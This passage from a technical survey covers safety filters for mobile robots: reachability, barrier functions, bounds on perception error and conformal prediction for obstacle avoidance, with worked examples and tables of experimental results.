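| Distance from the wall | h | Braking with the switch | Least braking with the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 m | 0.60 | None | None |
| 0.75 m | 0.30 | None | 0.2 m/s² |
| 0.60 m | 0.15 | None | 0.3 m/s² |
| 0.45 m | 0 | 0.4 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |

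A suitable h is hard to find. The plain distance to the wall does not work because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the braking command that the filter adjusts. According to Derajić, hand-designed barrier functions often cover only part of the safe set or require more than the motors can deliver. The Hamilton-Jacobi value function accounts for the motors' limits, but it can have sharp creases where the gradient in the condition does not exist.

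A filter may also reach a state in which no command satisfies the condition. Many filters then permit a small violation so that the robot still receives a command, but the guarantee does not apply during the violation. The basic condition also relies on knowing the state z exactly, and versions that account for measurement errors need extra terms.

### Updating the safe set in an unknown building

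Both filters need the locations of obstacles to compute anything, and a robot in an unfamiliar office does not have them. Bajcsy and colleagues solve this with the rule described earlier, treating unobserved space as an obstacle. At the start, the only known free space is a small region, a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres in their main example. They compute the safe set inside that region and let the robot drive with the switch filter. As the robot drives, its sensor adds free space to the map, and the computer calculates a new, larger safe set.

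The robot therefore never enters a state from which it might be unable to avoid unobserved space. If it approaches a blind corner too fast to stop or turn away before leaving the floor it has seen, the filter intervenes, even if nothing is behind the corner.

In a building where nothing moves, a slow computer does not endanger the robot under this scheme. The known free space only grows, so an old safe set may be too small but is never too large. Slow updates do make the filter interfere with the planner more often. This interference would be considerable with the standard method, because the full solution took up to 52 seconds on average in the paper's tests.

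Bajcsy and colleagues reduced this time in two steps. The first is a warm start, which keeps the old value function and resets it to the signed distance only at states that have just become free. They prove that the resulting safe set is never larger than the true one. This holds because new free space can only increase the signed distance, so the old values are nowhere above the new distance, and starting the calculation from lower values cannot produce a higher result.

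The second step is a local update. The computer lists the newly free states and their neighbours on the grid and updates only those. After each update, it removes from the list the states whose value has not changed and adds the neighbours of the rest. The change spreads outwards from the newly free space until the list is empty.

They tested the method in simulation with a laser scanner that had a 360-degree view and a range of 3 metres, and with a camera that had a 60-degree view and a range of 20 metres. They combined each sensor with two planners. One was RRT, which grows a tree of random path segments, and the other uses splines.

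| Sensor and planner | Full solution | Warm start | Warm start with local update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, RRT | 45.7 s | 26.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Camera, splines | 51.7 s | 12.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Laser scanner, RRT | 21.1 s | 6.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Laser scanner, splines | 25.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.2 s |

The local update wrongly classified only about 0.2 to 0.5% of the states as unsafe. The car reached its goal without a collision in every combination, although both planners made choices that could have led to one. The filter intervened more often with the camera because its narrow view leaves more of the surroundings unobserved.

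These times come from MATLAB code on a desktop computer, without parallel processing. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) reports 53 to 248 milliseconds for re-solving a three-variable problem from scratch. Speed is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a simple ground robot. It is still an obstacle for a drone, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and faster hardware does little to offset that growth.

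### The tests around a learned planner

Bajcsy and colleagues next applied the filter to LB-WayPtNav, first in a simulated Stanford building. The robot had to drive through a very narrow hallway and then through a door. For this test and the next, they added speed to the state, so the control inputs were acceleration and turn rate, both within the TurtleBot's limits. This robot could stop and turn on the spot.

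Without the filter, the robot drove through the hallway but hit the door. By then the door filled most of the camera image, and the network still placed its waypoint straight ahead. With the filter, the robot turned on the spot near the door, which brought more of the surroundings into view, and then drove through the doorway to its goal. The filter is designed only to avoid collisions, but here the turn also helped the robot find its way.

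In the hardware test, a TurtleBot with a stereo camera had to get around a corner in a cluttered room. With the planner alone, the robot cut the corner too closely and drove into the chair mentioned earlier. With the filter, it steered away from the chair, returned to the planner's control and reached the goal. Bajcsy and colleagues show only one path with the filter and one without, so the test demonstrates that the method can run on a real robot but does not measure how often it prevents a collision.

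They had also mapped the room in advance, because building the map during the run caused long delays and inaccuracies. To imitate a sensor with a limited range, the software released only the part of the map within the camera's current field of view. The test therefore left out deciding from live images which parts of the floor are free, which would be the hardest step in an unfamiliar building.

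In both tests the filter had better information than the planner. The planner's network used only a single colour image, while the filter received the obstacles from the building scan in the simulation and from the finished map on the robot. Part of the benefit came from this better information, but the tests do not show how much. If the planner and filter had both depended on a depth camera that misses black tyres, they would have failed at the same place.

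### What the guarantee covers

The proof assumes that the sensor measures everything within its range correctly, that the robot's state estimate is exact, that nothing in the building moves, and that the disturbance stays within its limits.

| Fault | Covered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A waypoint behind an obstacle or too close to it | Yes | The filter overrides the planner before a collision becomes unavoidable |
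| An obstacle in space the sensor has not covered | Yes | That space already counts as an obstacle |
| Slipping wheels or a push within the assumed limits | Yes | The disturbance in the game includes them |
| An obstacle that perception reports as free space | No | The safe set includes states that lead into it |
| A wrong estimate of position or speed | No | The filter looks up the value of the wrong state |
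| A person who walks towards the robot | No | The computation treats all obstacles as stationary |

In the fourth case, the filter gives no protection against the glass partition in the unfamiliar office. Suppose the glass is 50 centimetres in front of the robot, a wall stands 3 metres behind the glass, and the depth camera detects only the wall. At 0.6 metres per second, the filter calculates a V of 3.05 metres, so it leaves the planner in control and the robot hits the glass at full speed. A larger disturbance limit would hardly help, because it accounts for errors in the robot's motion and not for an obstacle the camera missed.

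Later correct readings do not necessarily repair the mistake. In the method by Bajcsy and colleagues, the map of free space is the union of everything the sensor has reported as free. If one image shows the floor behind a black tyre as free and the next image shows the tyre, the union still contains the tyre's position. An engineer could let new readings remove free space, but the proof for the warm start assumes that free space only grows, so the old value function could then be too high. The robot might also already be unable to avoid the tyre.

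Derajić states the general requirement that the robot's current state must lie inside the new safe set whenever new information replaces the old one. A filter cannot ensure this, even if it has enforced the old set correctly. The sensors therefore have to detect each obstacle while the robot still has time to avoid it, which limits the robot's speed and sets a minimum sensing range.

Errors in the robot's position estimate have a more gradual effect. Suppose the robot estimates that it is 45 centimetres from a wall when the true distance is 35. It starts full braking at the estimated edge of the safe set and hits the wall at about 0.28 metres per second. The error matters most for obstacles stored from earlier images, because their positions in the map depend on the robot's position estimate at the time. A sensor that measures the distance to the wall directly avoids this problem while the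 wall is in view.

The robot must start braking much earlier for a person walking towards it. The TurtleBot needs 1.5 seconds to brake from full speed, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.1 metres in that time. The robot would have to start braking when they are 2.55 metres apart to be at rest when they meet, but the calculation for a stationary obstacle allows it to wait until 45 centimetres. Reachability can include moving obstacles if the engineer supplies a prediction of their motion or a limit on their speed. A worst-case limit doesn't require predicting where people will go, but in a dense crowd it can rule out every movement the robot could make.

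### Learned approximations of the safe set

A grid solution is valid for only one arrangement of obstacles. Several groups have trained neural networks to approximate the value function for many arrangements, so the robot can obtain V within milliseconds when its surroundings change. The networks also handle vehicles with too many variables for a grid. Unlike a grid solution, however, they come with no proof that every state they classify as safe is safe.

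Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, built such a filter for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Their network computes V from a laser scan without first building a map. It also receives an estimate of how far the robot's recent movements have departed from a simple model of its motion. On a slippery floor this estimate rises and the filter becomes more cautious, but the estimate covers only errors in the motion. They report that the same filter kept the robot safe with learned and model-based planners and under human control, in narrow corridors, on rough ground and among moving obstacles.

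Derajić's networks are built so that the filter can never classify a position inside a mapped obstacle as safe, whatever errors the network makes. The true V can never exceed the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the network predicts an amount that the software subtracts from the measured distance, and this amount cannot be negative. In the wall example, it would be the braking distance. If the network underestimates the braking distance, the filter will still intervene too late. The dissertation reports better collision avoidance than with purely geometric and hand-designed methods, in simulations and on real ground and aerial robots. The most recent version replaces the grid solutions in training with a search over extreme control inputs, and it handles vehicles with up to 13 variables.

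The most serious remaining errors are those where the network classifies an unsafe state as safe, because the robot can then collide. The opposite error only restricts the robot's movement somewhat. Jang and Xiao prove that a common training method tends towards the more serious error. The method trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as closely as possible at sampled states. The true value function has creases, for example where passing a pillar on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right. A network can satisfy the equation everywhere except on such creases and still output values that are too high, but never values that are too low.

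Their own method penalises the network only when its value would fall even along the best motion, which indicates that the value is too high. It also rewards the network for a large safe set, so the set starts out smaller than the true one and grows towards it. The training also searches for obstacle arrangements in which the network's value violates this condition and trains on them again. To keep the number of arrangements manageable, the network receives only the obstacles that the vehicle could come close to within the time considered, up to a maximum of six. If there are more, the software merges neighbouring obstacles into larger discs.

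They compared this method with six others on a simulated Dubins car, whose true safe set they computed on a grid. The table shows results for five methods in nine kinds of obstacle layout. OCR is the method by Lin and colleagues, and ORN-CBF is one of Derajić's. HJRNO and certFNO are networks that convert a picture of the whole obstacle field into a value function.

| Method | Share of the true safe set found | Unsafe states classified as safe | Highest collision rate |
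|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Xiao | 96.7% to 99.9% | None found | 0% |
| OCR | 99.2% to 100% | In every scene | 1.1% |
| ORN-CBF | 98.8% to 100% | In every scene | 2.7% |
| HJRNO | 98.0% to 99.8% | In every scene | 14.6% |
| certFNO | 59.3% to 95.1% | In two of the nine layouts | 1.2% |

A method can find nearly the whole safe set and still cause collisions, because it also classifies some unsafe states just outside the set as safe. Jang and Xiao retrained the other methods for their own family of obstacles and had to convert the input for some of them, so an independent comparison might give different results. Their own method failed only in three further layouts, where more than six obstacles were within the car's reach.

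Another approach in the comparison computes a value function for each obstacle separately and takes the lowest of the values. This is unsafe because a car that drives into a dead end may be able to avoid the left wall by turning right and the right wall by turning left, but it cannot do both. Even with exact values for the individual obstacles, this approach led to collisions in 1.3% of the dead-end runs.

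Jang and Xiao tested their network on a simulated drone with ten variables, too many to compute the true safe set on a grid. They instead compared the results with a set they found by trying about a thousand command sequences from each state. Among a few obstacles, the network found 99.5% of that set, and 0.004% of the runs had collisions. Among many obstacles, it found only 79%, and the collision rate rose to 0.16%. The drop in coverage came mostly from merged obstacles that were larger than any in the training data. DeepReach, a method that trains a new network for each scene, found 99.8% of the set in a large room but collided in 13.2% of the runs there.

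These figures offer less assurance than the grid solution. Jang and Xiao claim no formal proof for the trained network, and their model contains no disturbance, so the comparison does not cover wind or slipping wheels. Their method also covers only a limited time ahead, and a state that is safe for that time may become unsafe afterwards. The network relies on a correct and complete list of obstacles.

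## Making the envelope hold despite bounded perception errors

A robot that needs 45 centimetres to stop will hit a wall if it starts braking at an estimated distance of 45 centimetres when the true distance is 35. If its engineers know that the estimate is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres, they can have the filter subtract 10 centimetres from every estimate. The robot then starts braking at an estimated 55 centimetres and stops in time. Errors in the speed estimate need a margin too. If a robot that measures its speed as 0.6 metres per second could be driving at 0.65, the filter has to allow for a braking distance of 53 centimetres instead of 45 and intervene at an estimated 63.

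Several methods generalise this calculation by taking a bound on the perception error and tightening the envelope by the worst-case effect of an error within that bound. This replaces the assumption that perception is perfect with the weaker assumption that the bound is correct. The methods differ mainly in whether they apply the bound in the training examples, the safety filter or the planned route.

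### Prediction error as a disturbance during training

Li and colleagues apply the bound before the robot drives at all. They wanted to get LB-WayPtNav through narrow doorways. A wrong waypoint pulls the robot off its best path much as a push would, so they add the network's error to the dynamics model as a disturbance:

x′ = v cos φ + dₓ

y′ = v sin φ + dᵧ

v′ = a

φ′ = ω + d_φ

The push (dₓ, dᵧ) can reach 0.05 metres per second in any direction, and d_φ can reach 0.15 radians per second. Over the 1.5 seconds between two training waypoints, these can add up to a shift of 7.5 centimetres and a turn of 13 degrees.

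The expert, which has the full map, uses two values for each state. The time-to-reach V_R is the shortest time in which the robot can get to the goal without a collision under the worst disturbance. The time-to-collision V_C is the longest time for which it can avoid hitting anything under the worst disturbance. Both come from Hamilton-Jacobi equations, and the cost combines them:

J = V_R + 30(V_max − V_C)

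V_max is the highest time-to-collision that the computation considers. Losing one second of time-to-collision is therefore penalized as much as 30 extra seconds of travel. Positions near a door frame have a short time-to-collision, so the expert drives through the middle of the opening. Unlike the older expert's fixed margin, this calculation accounts for the robot's ability to steer back.

Li and colleagues tested five networks on 200 tasks with narrow openings, in a building absent from the training data. The reported percentages fit 199 tasks rather than 200. The robots took four images per second. The reported times cover only successful runs.

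| Network | Training cost | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | New, with disturbances | 63.8% | 21.0 s |
| Waypoint | Older | 52.3% | 18.8 s |
| Waypoint | New, without disturbances | 49.2% | 16.2 s |
| End-to-end | New, with disturbances | 8.0% | 19.6 s |
| End-to-end | Older | 31.7% | 25.6 s |

Without disturbances, the new cost function did no better than the older one. Its paths were the fastest but ran so close to obstacles that small waypoint errors caused collisions. The gain therefore comes from the disturbances. Its size is uncertain, since a lead of 11.5 percentage points on this many tasks is compatible with a true lead of about 2 to 21 points. The end-to-end policy lost three quarters of its successes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the new expert's more nuanced speeds and turn rates, which are harder for a network to reproduce directly.

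More frequent images, up to the peak at four per second, helped the network with the new cost function more than the one with the older function. The older expert's paths tended to cut corners, which often left the robot in positions it could not recover from. On a real TurtleBot, the network with the older cost function hit the wall at full speed in each of three settings, while the one with the new function got through the doorways and reached the goal.

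The method makes collisions less likely but does not guarantee safety. None of these results shows that the network's errors stay within the limits. Li and colleagues chose the limits from experience with their experiments and leave a more accurate bound to future work. The effect of a waypoint error also depends on how long the path takes. If a waypoint is 20 centimetres off at the end of a 4-second path, it shifts the robot by an average of 0.05 metres per second. On a 2-second path, the same error shifts it by 0.1 metres per second, which exceeds the limit. The robot has no safety filter to intervene when this happens, and more than a third of the tasks still failed.

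### A barrier condition that allows for wrong estimates

A safety filter can apply the bound while the robot is driving. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from the ordinary barrier condition, which limits how fast the safety function h may fall. Suppose that a robot at position x drives towards a wall at position D, and the filter sets its speed v directly. With h = D − x, the ordinary condition is

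v ≤ γ(D − x)

The filter only has an estimate x̂, which is wrong by at most ε. The wall could therefore be closer than the estimate suggests by up to ε, and the condition becomes

v ≤ γ(D − x̂ − ε)

If γ = 1 per second, the wall is at position 5 metres, and the robot estimates its own position as 4 metres with an error of at most 0.3 metres, it may drive towards the wall at 0.7 metres per second instead of 1. At a true position of 4.3 metres, the ordinary condition with perfect perception would allow the same speed. At a true position of 3.7 metres, the robot could safely have driven at 1.3 metres per second, so the margin cuts its speed by nearly half. The robot comes to rest at an estimated 0.3 metres from the wall, so its true distance is between 0 and 0.6 metres.

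The general condition is

∇h · f(ẑ, u) − ε(A + B‖u‖) ≥ −γh(ẑ)

where ẑ is the estimated state and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. A and B are limits on how much the terms of the condition can change when the state changes by one unit. A covers the terms without the command and B covers the term that the command multiplies. In the wall example, A equals γ and B is zero. B matters when an error changes the effect of a command. If the robot's heading is uncertain, for example, so is the rate at which a given speed takes it towards the wall, and this uncertainty grows with the speed.

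Standard software can still find the filter's command efficiently. Dean, Taylor and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays in the safe set if the bound is correct and a permitted command always exists. If ε is large, there may be no permitted command. Their practical version then allows a violation, as many barrier filters do.

They also use the condition in the other direction, to calculate how much error each state can tolerate and how many training images it needs. Their simple error model assumes that the error at a state is at most

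Lr + σ/√n

where n is the number of training images taken within a distance r of that state, L describes how fast the error grows with distance, and σ describes the noise in the training data. With r = 0.2 metres, L = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 metres, for example, a state that tolerates 30 centimetres of error needs 7 images nearby. One that tolerates 20 centimetres needs more than 25, and one that tolerates 15 needs more than 100. Engineers should therefore collect most of their images where the tolerance is smallest. At a tolerance of 10 centimetres or less, no number of images within that radius is enough.

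The test used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to keep its balance. A program trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a fixed camera. With the ordinary filter, the Segway left its safe set. With the new filter and ε set to 0.2, it stayed inside, although the largest error in that run, 0.201, slightly exceeded the bound. The results come from one run with each filter, and the camera always viewed the scene it was calibrated for. They illustrate the mechanism but do not show how to obtain ε in an unfamiliar building.

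### Perception contracts

A constant ε requires the same accuracy everywhere. A perception contract instead specifies, for each state, which outputs the perception module may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every safe state, and in all the weather and lighting the engineers consider, the module's real output is one of the permitted ones.
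- **Correctness:** every permitted output leads the controller to a command that keeps the vehicle in the safe set.

The engineers can check correctness with the dynamics model alone, without analysing the neural network. They have to test conformance on data.

Suppose that the robot in front of the wall sets its speed to the estimated distance minus 0.3 metres, per second, and gets a new estimate every half second. If the true distance is d and the estimate is too long by e, the robot moves 0.5(d + e − 0.3) metres before the next estimate. It does not run into the wall as long as

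e ≤ d + 0.3

The contract allows perception to overstate the distance to an obstacle by up to 2.3 metres when the obstacle is 2 metres away, but by only 40 centimetres when it is 10 centimetres away. Chakraborty and Bansal often found the largest errors close to the obstacle, where the contract is strictest.

Contracts can also identify the conditions in which a vehicle should not operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that refines a contract using both data and the safety requirement, and applies it to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The result describes the states and surroundings in which the manoeuvre is safe, and can reveal possible hazards such as a low sun.

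A perception contract takes the true state as its input, but the vehicle does not know that state while moving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore proposes an inverse contract, which takes the perception output and gives the possible error. The controller can then allow for every state that fits the output.

Miao and colleagues built such an inverse contract for a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. One network detects the car ahead and another detects the lane. A third network, trained on 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states, receives their combined output. Its weights are partly random, so repeated queries give different answers, which together form the set of possible states. The controller acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. For the robot in front of the wall, that state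 is the position nearest the wall, so the method gives the same result as subtracting ε.

This step works only if a command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in all the others. That is true of braking behind another car, but not always of steering. If the set includes positions near both edges of the lane, steering away from one edge takes the car towards the other.

The test covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The inverse contract made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased driving time by an average of 2.8%.

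In the remaining 12 scenarios, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state lay outside the predicted set. In separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one steering method, in 12 with the second and in 6 with the third. This may be because the methods took the car to different states, some of which the contract described less well.

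The shape of the set also matters. Du, Kim and Lyu (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, criticise earlier inverse contracts for using a single ellipse. An ellipse around an L-shaped sofa also covers the free floor in the corner of the L. Their network covers the possible obstacle area with up to seven smaller ellipses, and a barrier function keeps the robot out of each. Training rewards covering the true obstacle and penalises covering free floor. Without the penalty, the ellipses contained every obstacle point around a sofa but took up about ten times as much floor. A high coverage rate alone is therefore easy to achieve and is little evidence that the set is useful.

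Each method had 50 simulated trials in each of two furnished scenes. The robot succeeded in 88% and 90% of trials with several ellipses per obstacle, 76% and 74% with one ellipse for everything, and 70% and 86% with two ellipses. The smaller differences could be due to chance. With several ellipses per obstacle, the robot also took shorter routes because it could use gaps that a single ellipse would have closed. But it still failed in about one trial in ten, even though the sets covered at least 95% of the obstacle points in more than 98% of time steps in these scenes. Some failures may have been timeouts instead of collisions, since a trial also failed if the robot needed more than 500 steps.

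### A margin that grows with unfamiliar input

Yun and Azizan (2025) argue in *ATOM-CBF* that an error bound measured on familiar data can be far too small for unfamiliar data. They also note that tests of such bounds had mostly used constant offsets or older regression methods instead of deep networks. Their filter keeps the measurement-robust condition but recalculates ε for each new sensor reading.

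Yun and Azizan calculate the error margin from an uncertainty score, which should be low for familiar readings and high for unfamiliar ones. They find the highest ratio of actual error to score in the calibration data and multiply each new score by it. For example, if the highest ratio came from an error of 10 centimetres at a score of 0.05, a new reading with a score of 0.4 gets a margin of 80 centimetres.

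The two scores tested were Deep Ensembles and SCOD. Deep Ensembles trains several networks and measures how much their outputs disagree. SCOD needs only one network and compares its sensitivity at a new reading with its sensitivity on the training data.

In the first experiment, a simulated model race car had to pass one obstacle using a laser scanner. Its perception network had trained on small circular obstacles, and the test used squares, triangles and stars that were several times as large. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs with these shapes.

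| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with Deep Ensembles | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The absence of collisions is strong evidence of safety on this task, but the theorem behind the condition does not explain it. With SCOD, the margin covered the actual distance error only 21% of the time and the heading error 54% of the time, so the bound was usually wrong. The car may have stayed safe anyway because A and B are worst-case values, which make the filter more cautious than most situations require. Yun and Azizan describe their assurance as empirical and say that high coverage was not their goal.

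The results also depend on a few calibration points. A point with a very low score and a moderate error has a huge ratio of error to score, so Yun and Azizan discard points whose score is far from the average. When they kept these points, the car with SCOD reached its goal in 28.3% of the runs and got stuck in the rest.

In the second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot used a colour camera. Its network was trained on spheres in high-contrast scenes and tested on a cube in fog-like conditions. The robot collided in 97 of 100 trials with the ordinary filter and in none with ATOM-CBF. The planner was designed to steer the robot towards the obstacle and had no goal to reach, so a robot that stood still would also have avoided every collision. Both experiments used a single stationary obstacle whose size was given to the filter. The method also depends on the score rising for unfamiliar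 input, because the margin stays small if the score stays low, even when the network is wrong.

### Routes with better perception

A planner can avoid places where perception is poor instead of widening the margin there. VISION-SLS, by Leeman and colleagues, does this with its position-dependent error bound. For each moment of the plan, it computes the set of all states the robot could be in, given the disturbances and the bound. These sets form a tube around the planned path, and the whole tube must stay clear of obstacles.

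The tube's width depends on the route and on the controller's gains, which set how strongly it reacts to its readings. Higher gains correct more of the effect of wind or slipping wheels but also pass on more of the perception error. The software therefore optimises the route, the gains and the tube together.

Leeman and colleagues compared this with two other planners. One chooses its route as if perception were perfect, and the other looks for places with better readings but keeps no safety margin. The table gives success rates from 750 simulated runs for each planner on each task.

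| Task | VISION-SLS | Route assumes perfect perception | No safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot with accurate readings in one region | 100% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| Car park with a partly blocked overhead view | 98.5% | 93.5% | 48.1% |
| Drone with an on-board camera | 100% | 100% | 29.5% |

Better routes helped less than the safety margin did. On the drone task, choosing the route as if perception were perfect did no harm, though it produced wider tubes. In the car park, VISION-SLS still broke a safety constraint in 1.6% of runs, compared with 27.9% for the baseline that predicts only the distance to the nearest obstacle. The 1.6% rate is consistent with a bound that covered about 99% of the test positions.

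There is much less real-world evidence. A TurtleBot reached its goal in an office three times and stayed inside the computed tube each time. Planning takes a few seconds (3.6 for the car). The error bound covers only the robot's own state, so it would not account for mistakes in locating obstacles in an unfamiliar building.

### Safety functions learned from sensor readings

*Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp et al., 2022) presents LOCUS, a controller that does not use a state estimate. Its learned barrier function takes laser-scanner readings as input, so the controller needs no bound on position error. A second learned function, a control Lyapunov function, decreases as the robot approaches its goal.

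The two functions can conflict, for example when the direct route leads into a dead end. LOCUS then switches from seeking the goal to exploring, where it ignores the progress condition but still enforces the barrier condition. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) reports that the functions were trained in a single randomly generated environment and worked without adaptation in new ones, both in simulation and on a real robot.

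However, the controller has to predict how its readings will change after each possible command. Yun and Azizan note that LOCUS makes this prediction with an approximate sensor model that is hard to extend to camera images. Predicting how a few laser distances change is much easier than predicting a whole image. The barrier function also cannot account for a glass partition that the laser passes through.

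### Where the bound comes from

All the bounds above come from particular data, but the guarantees depend on them holding in new places. Even a high coverage rate per image leaves a considerable risk over a whole run. If a bound holds for 99% of images and the errors are independent, the probability that it holds for all 20 images of a short drive is 82%. At 91.2%, the figure for the simulated car, the probability is only 16%. Real errors tend to cluster, so more runs would be free of violations than these figures suggest, but a bad run would contain many in a row.

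An error beyond the bound does not always cause a collision, as the Segway and the model race car show. For a collision, the robot would also have to be at the limit of its safe set at that moment, and the error would have to be in the dangerous direction. The methods are therefore more useful in practice than their formal assumptions suggest, but they don't guarantee safety when an error exceeds the bound.

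A second approach is to treat the error bound as a requirement rather than a fact. Before they have any images, engineers can use the dynamics model to calculate how much perception error the controller can tolerate at each state. They can then test whether the perception module meets that requirement. Passing the test doesn't prove that the module will meet it in the next building, but testers will know which errors matter. Conformal prediction can replace the largest observed error with a bound that holds with a stated probability, provided its assumptions about the new environment are true.

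### Why a missed object has no small bound

Position errors are often only centimetres, but a missed object can cause an error of several metres. In the earlier example, the camera misses the glass at 50 centimetres and detects only the wall at 3.5 metres, so ε would have to be 3 metres. With that margin, the robot would have to stop whenever it came within 3 metres of any detected obstacle, which would make it useless in an office.

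A set of possible states can describe this kind of error better than a single number. Suppose tests show that the perception module detects every glass partition within half a metre, but not reliably beyond that. When it reports "nothing ahead", there could still be a partition just over half a metre away. By the stopping formula, a TurtleBot that checks every quarter of a second can drive at up to 0.54 metres per second, only slightly below its top speed. A fast drone would have to slow down drastically. This approach works only if detection is reliable at short range. It does not help with the glass door that Chakraborty and Bansal's indoor robot treated as open space.

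Learned sets can also fill in obstacles that the sensor detects only in part. Du and colleagues show cases in which their ellipses covered parts of a sofa in the camera's blind spot, because the network had learned the likely shape. If the camera registers nothing, however, the network has no partial detection to extend. A different kind of sensor, such as ultrasound for glass, is then more dependable than a wider margin.

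### The cost of wide margins

A robot 40 centimetres wide has 20 centimetres to spare on each side when centred in an 80-centimetre doorway. If its sideways position estimate can be wrong by up to 15 centimetres, it can still pass safely by keeping the estimate within 5 centimetres of the middle. If the error can reach 25 centimetres, no estimated position guarantees a safe passage, so the filter keeps the robot out of a doorway it could physically fit through.

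A robot that gets stuck avoids a collision but fails at its task, and stopping may be dangerous, for instance in front of other traffic. With Deep Ensembles, the model race car got stuck in two thirds of its runs. The collision rate alone is therefore a poor measure of such methods and has to be reported together with the share of completed tasks.

The methods above reduce this drawback. Several small ellipses leave gaps open that one large ellipse would close, and SCOD gave the race car a much smaller margin than Deep Ensembles did, without any collisions. Li and colleagues got more robots through doorways by training them to drive down the middle, but the journeys were slower. A robot can also slow down near the opening and take more images, but this helps only if the additional images are more accurate. If every image has the same bias, the margin has to stay as wide as before.

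## Statistical guarantees for new environments

Conformal prediction uses perception errors measured in a set of environments to compute an error bound that holds in a new environment with a chosen probability. The method works with any perception module and doesn't assume a particular error distribution, but the new environment must come from the same population as the measured ones.

### From measured errors to a bound

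Suppose an engineer tests an obstacle detector in nine offices and records its largest error in each. Sorted by size, these errors, called scores, are 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 26, 31, 44 and 90 centimetres. If a tenth office comes from the same population, nothing sets it apart from the others in advance, so its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has a 20% chance of being among the two highest, and therefore an 80% chance of being at most 44 centimetres, the eighth smallest of the nine scores.

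For N calibration environments and a permitted failure probability ε, the bound is the score with the rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, the formula gives 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the bound is the 341st smallest score.

If the rank is higher than N, no score has that rank and the bound is infinite. For ε = 0.001, 400 environments are not enough, because the rank is 401 × 0.999 rounded up, which is 401. The smallest sufficient number is 999, where the rank is 999 and the bound is the largest score.

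The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. In practice she calibrates once and uses the same bound in every later room. If her 400 rooms happened to be easy, the bound will hold in fewer than 85% of later rooms. Across calibration sets, the probability that a bound of rank k holds in a new room follows a beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. For k = 341 and N = 400, this probability averages 85%, but for one calibration set in a hundred it is below about 81%.

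A stricter guarantee applies to the specific calibration set drawn. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) raise the rank of the chosen score until they can be 99% confident that their calibration set gives at least the promised probability. With 400 environments and ε = 0.15, they take the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

The stricter guarantee also needs more data when the allowed failure probability ε is small. A bound set at the largest of N scores has a (1 − ε)^N chance of holding with probability below 1 − ε, so N must be large enough to bring that chance down to 1%.

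| Permitted failure rate | Fewest environments, averaged over calibration sets | Fewest environments, 99% confidence in the set drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 46,050 |

At these minimum numbers of environments, the worst environment alone determines the bound. Adding more makes the bound less dependent on any one environment but doesn't improve the detector.

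### Perceive with Confidence

Dixit and colleagues applied this method to a four-legged robot that crosses a room with chairs in it. The robot perceives objects with 3DETR, a pretrained network that turns the point cloud from a depth camera into three-dimensional boxes around objects. The researchers generated 400 simulated rooms of 8 by 8 metres, each with one to five chairs copied from real furniture designs, and ran the detector from 2,000 fixed positions.

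A room's score is the smallest distance by which every side of every detected box must move outwards for the boxes to cover every chair visible from each position. If a chair leg sticks out of its box by 60 centimetres in one of 2,000 views and the detector is perfect in the rest, the score is still 60 centimetres. Chairs hidden from a position don't count there, because the planner treats the space behind an obstacle as unknown.

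The larger boxes would make the robot take different routes, causing closed-loop distribution shift. A score based on the views along one route would then no longer apply. Using the worst view keeps the bound valid because it covers every route. Engineers can therefore change the planner without calibrating again, provided it uses the sampled positions, because the calibration did not test what the detector reports between them.

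Averaging over views gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a detector misses part of a chair in 10% of the views in every room. It satisfies a 15% limit on the average miss rate, but a robot that takes ten images along its route has a 65% chance of at least one miss, if the views are independent.

**The filter.** Large boxes could leave the robot with nowhere to go, so Dixit and colleagues shrink the occupied space as new images arrive. A point remains occupied only if it lies inside the enlarged boxes in every image so far. For example, a chair stands between 3 and 3.5 metres ahead, and the bound is 0.73 metres:

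| Image | Detected box | Enlarged box | Still occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 to 3.6 m | 2.47 to 4.33 m | 2.47 to 4.33 m |
| 2 | 2.8 to 3.3 m | 2.07 to 4.03 m | 2.47 to 4.03 m |
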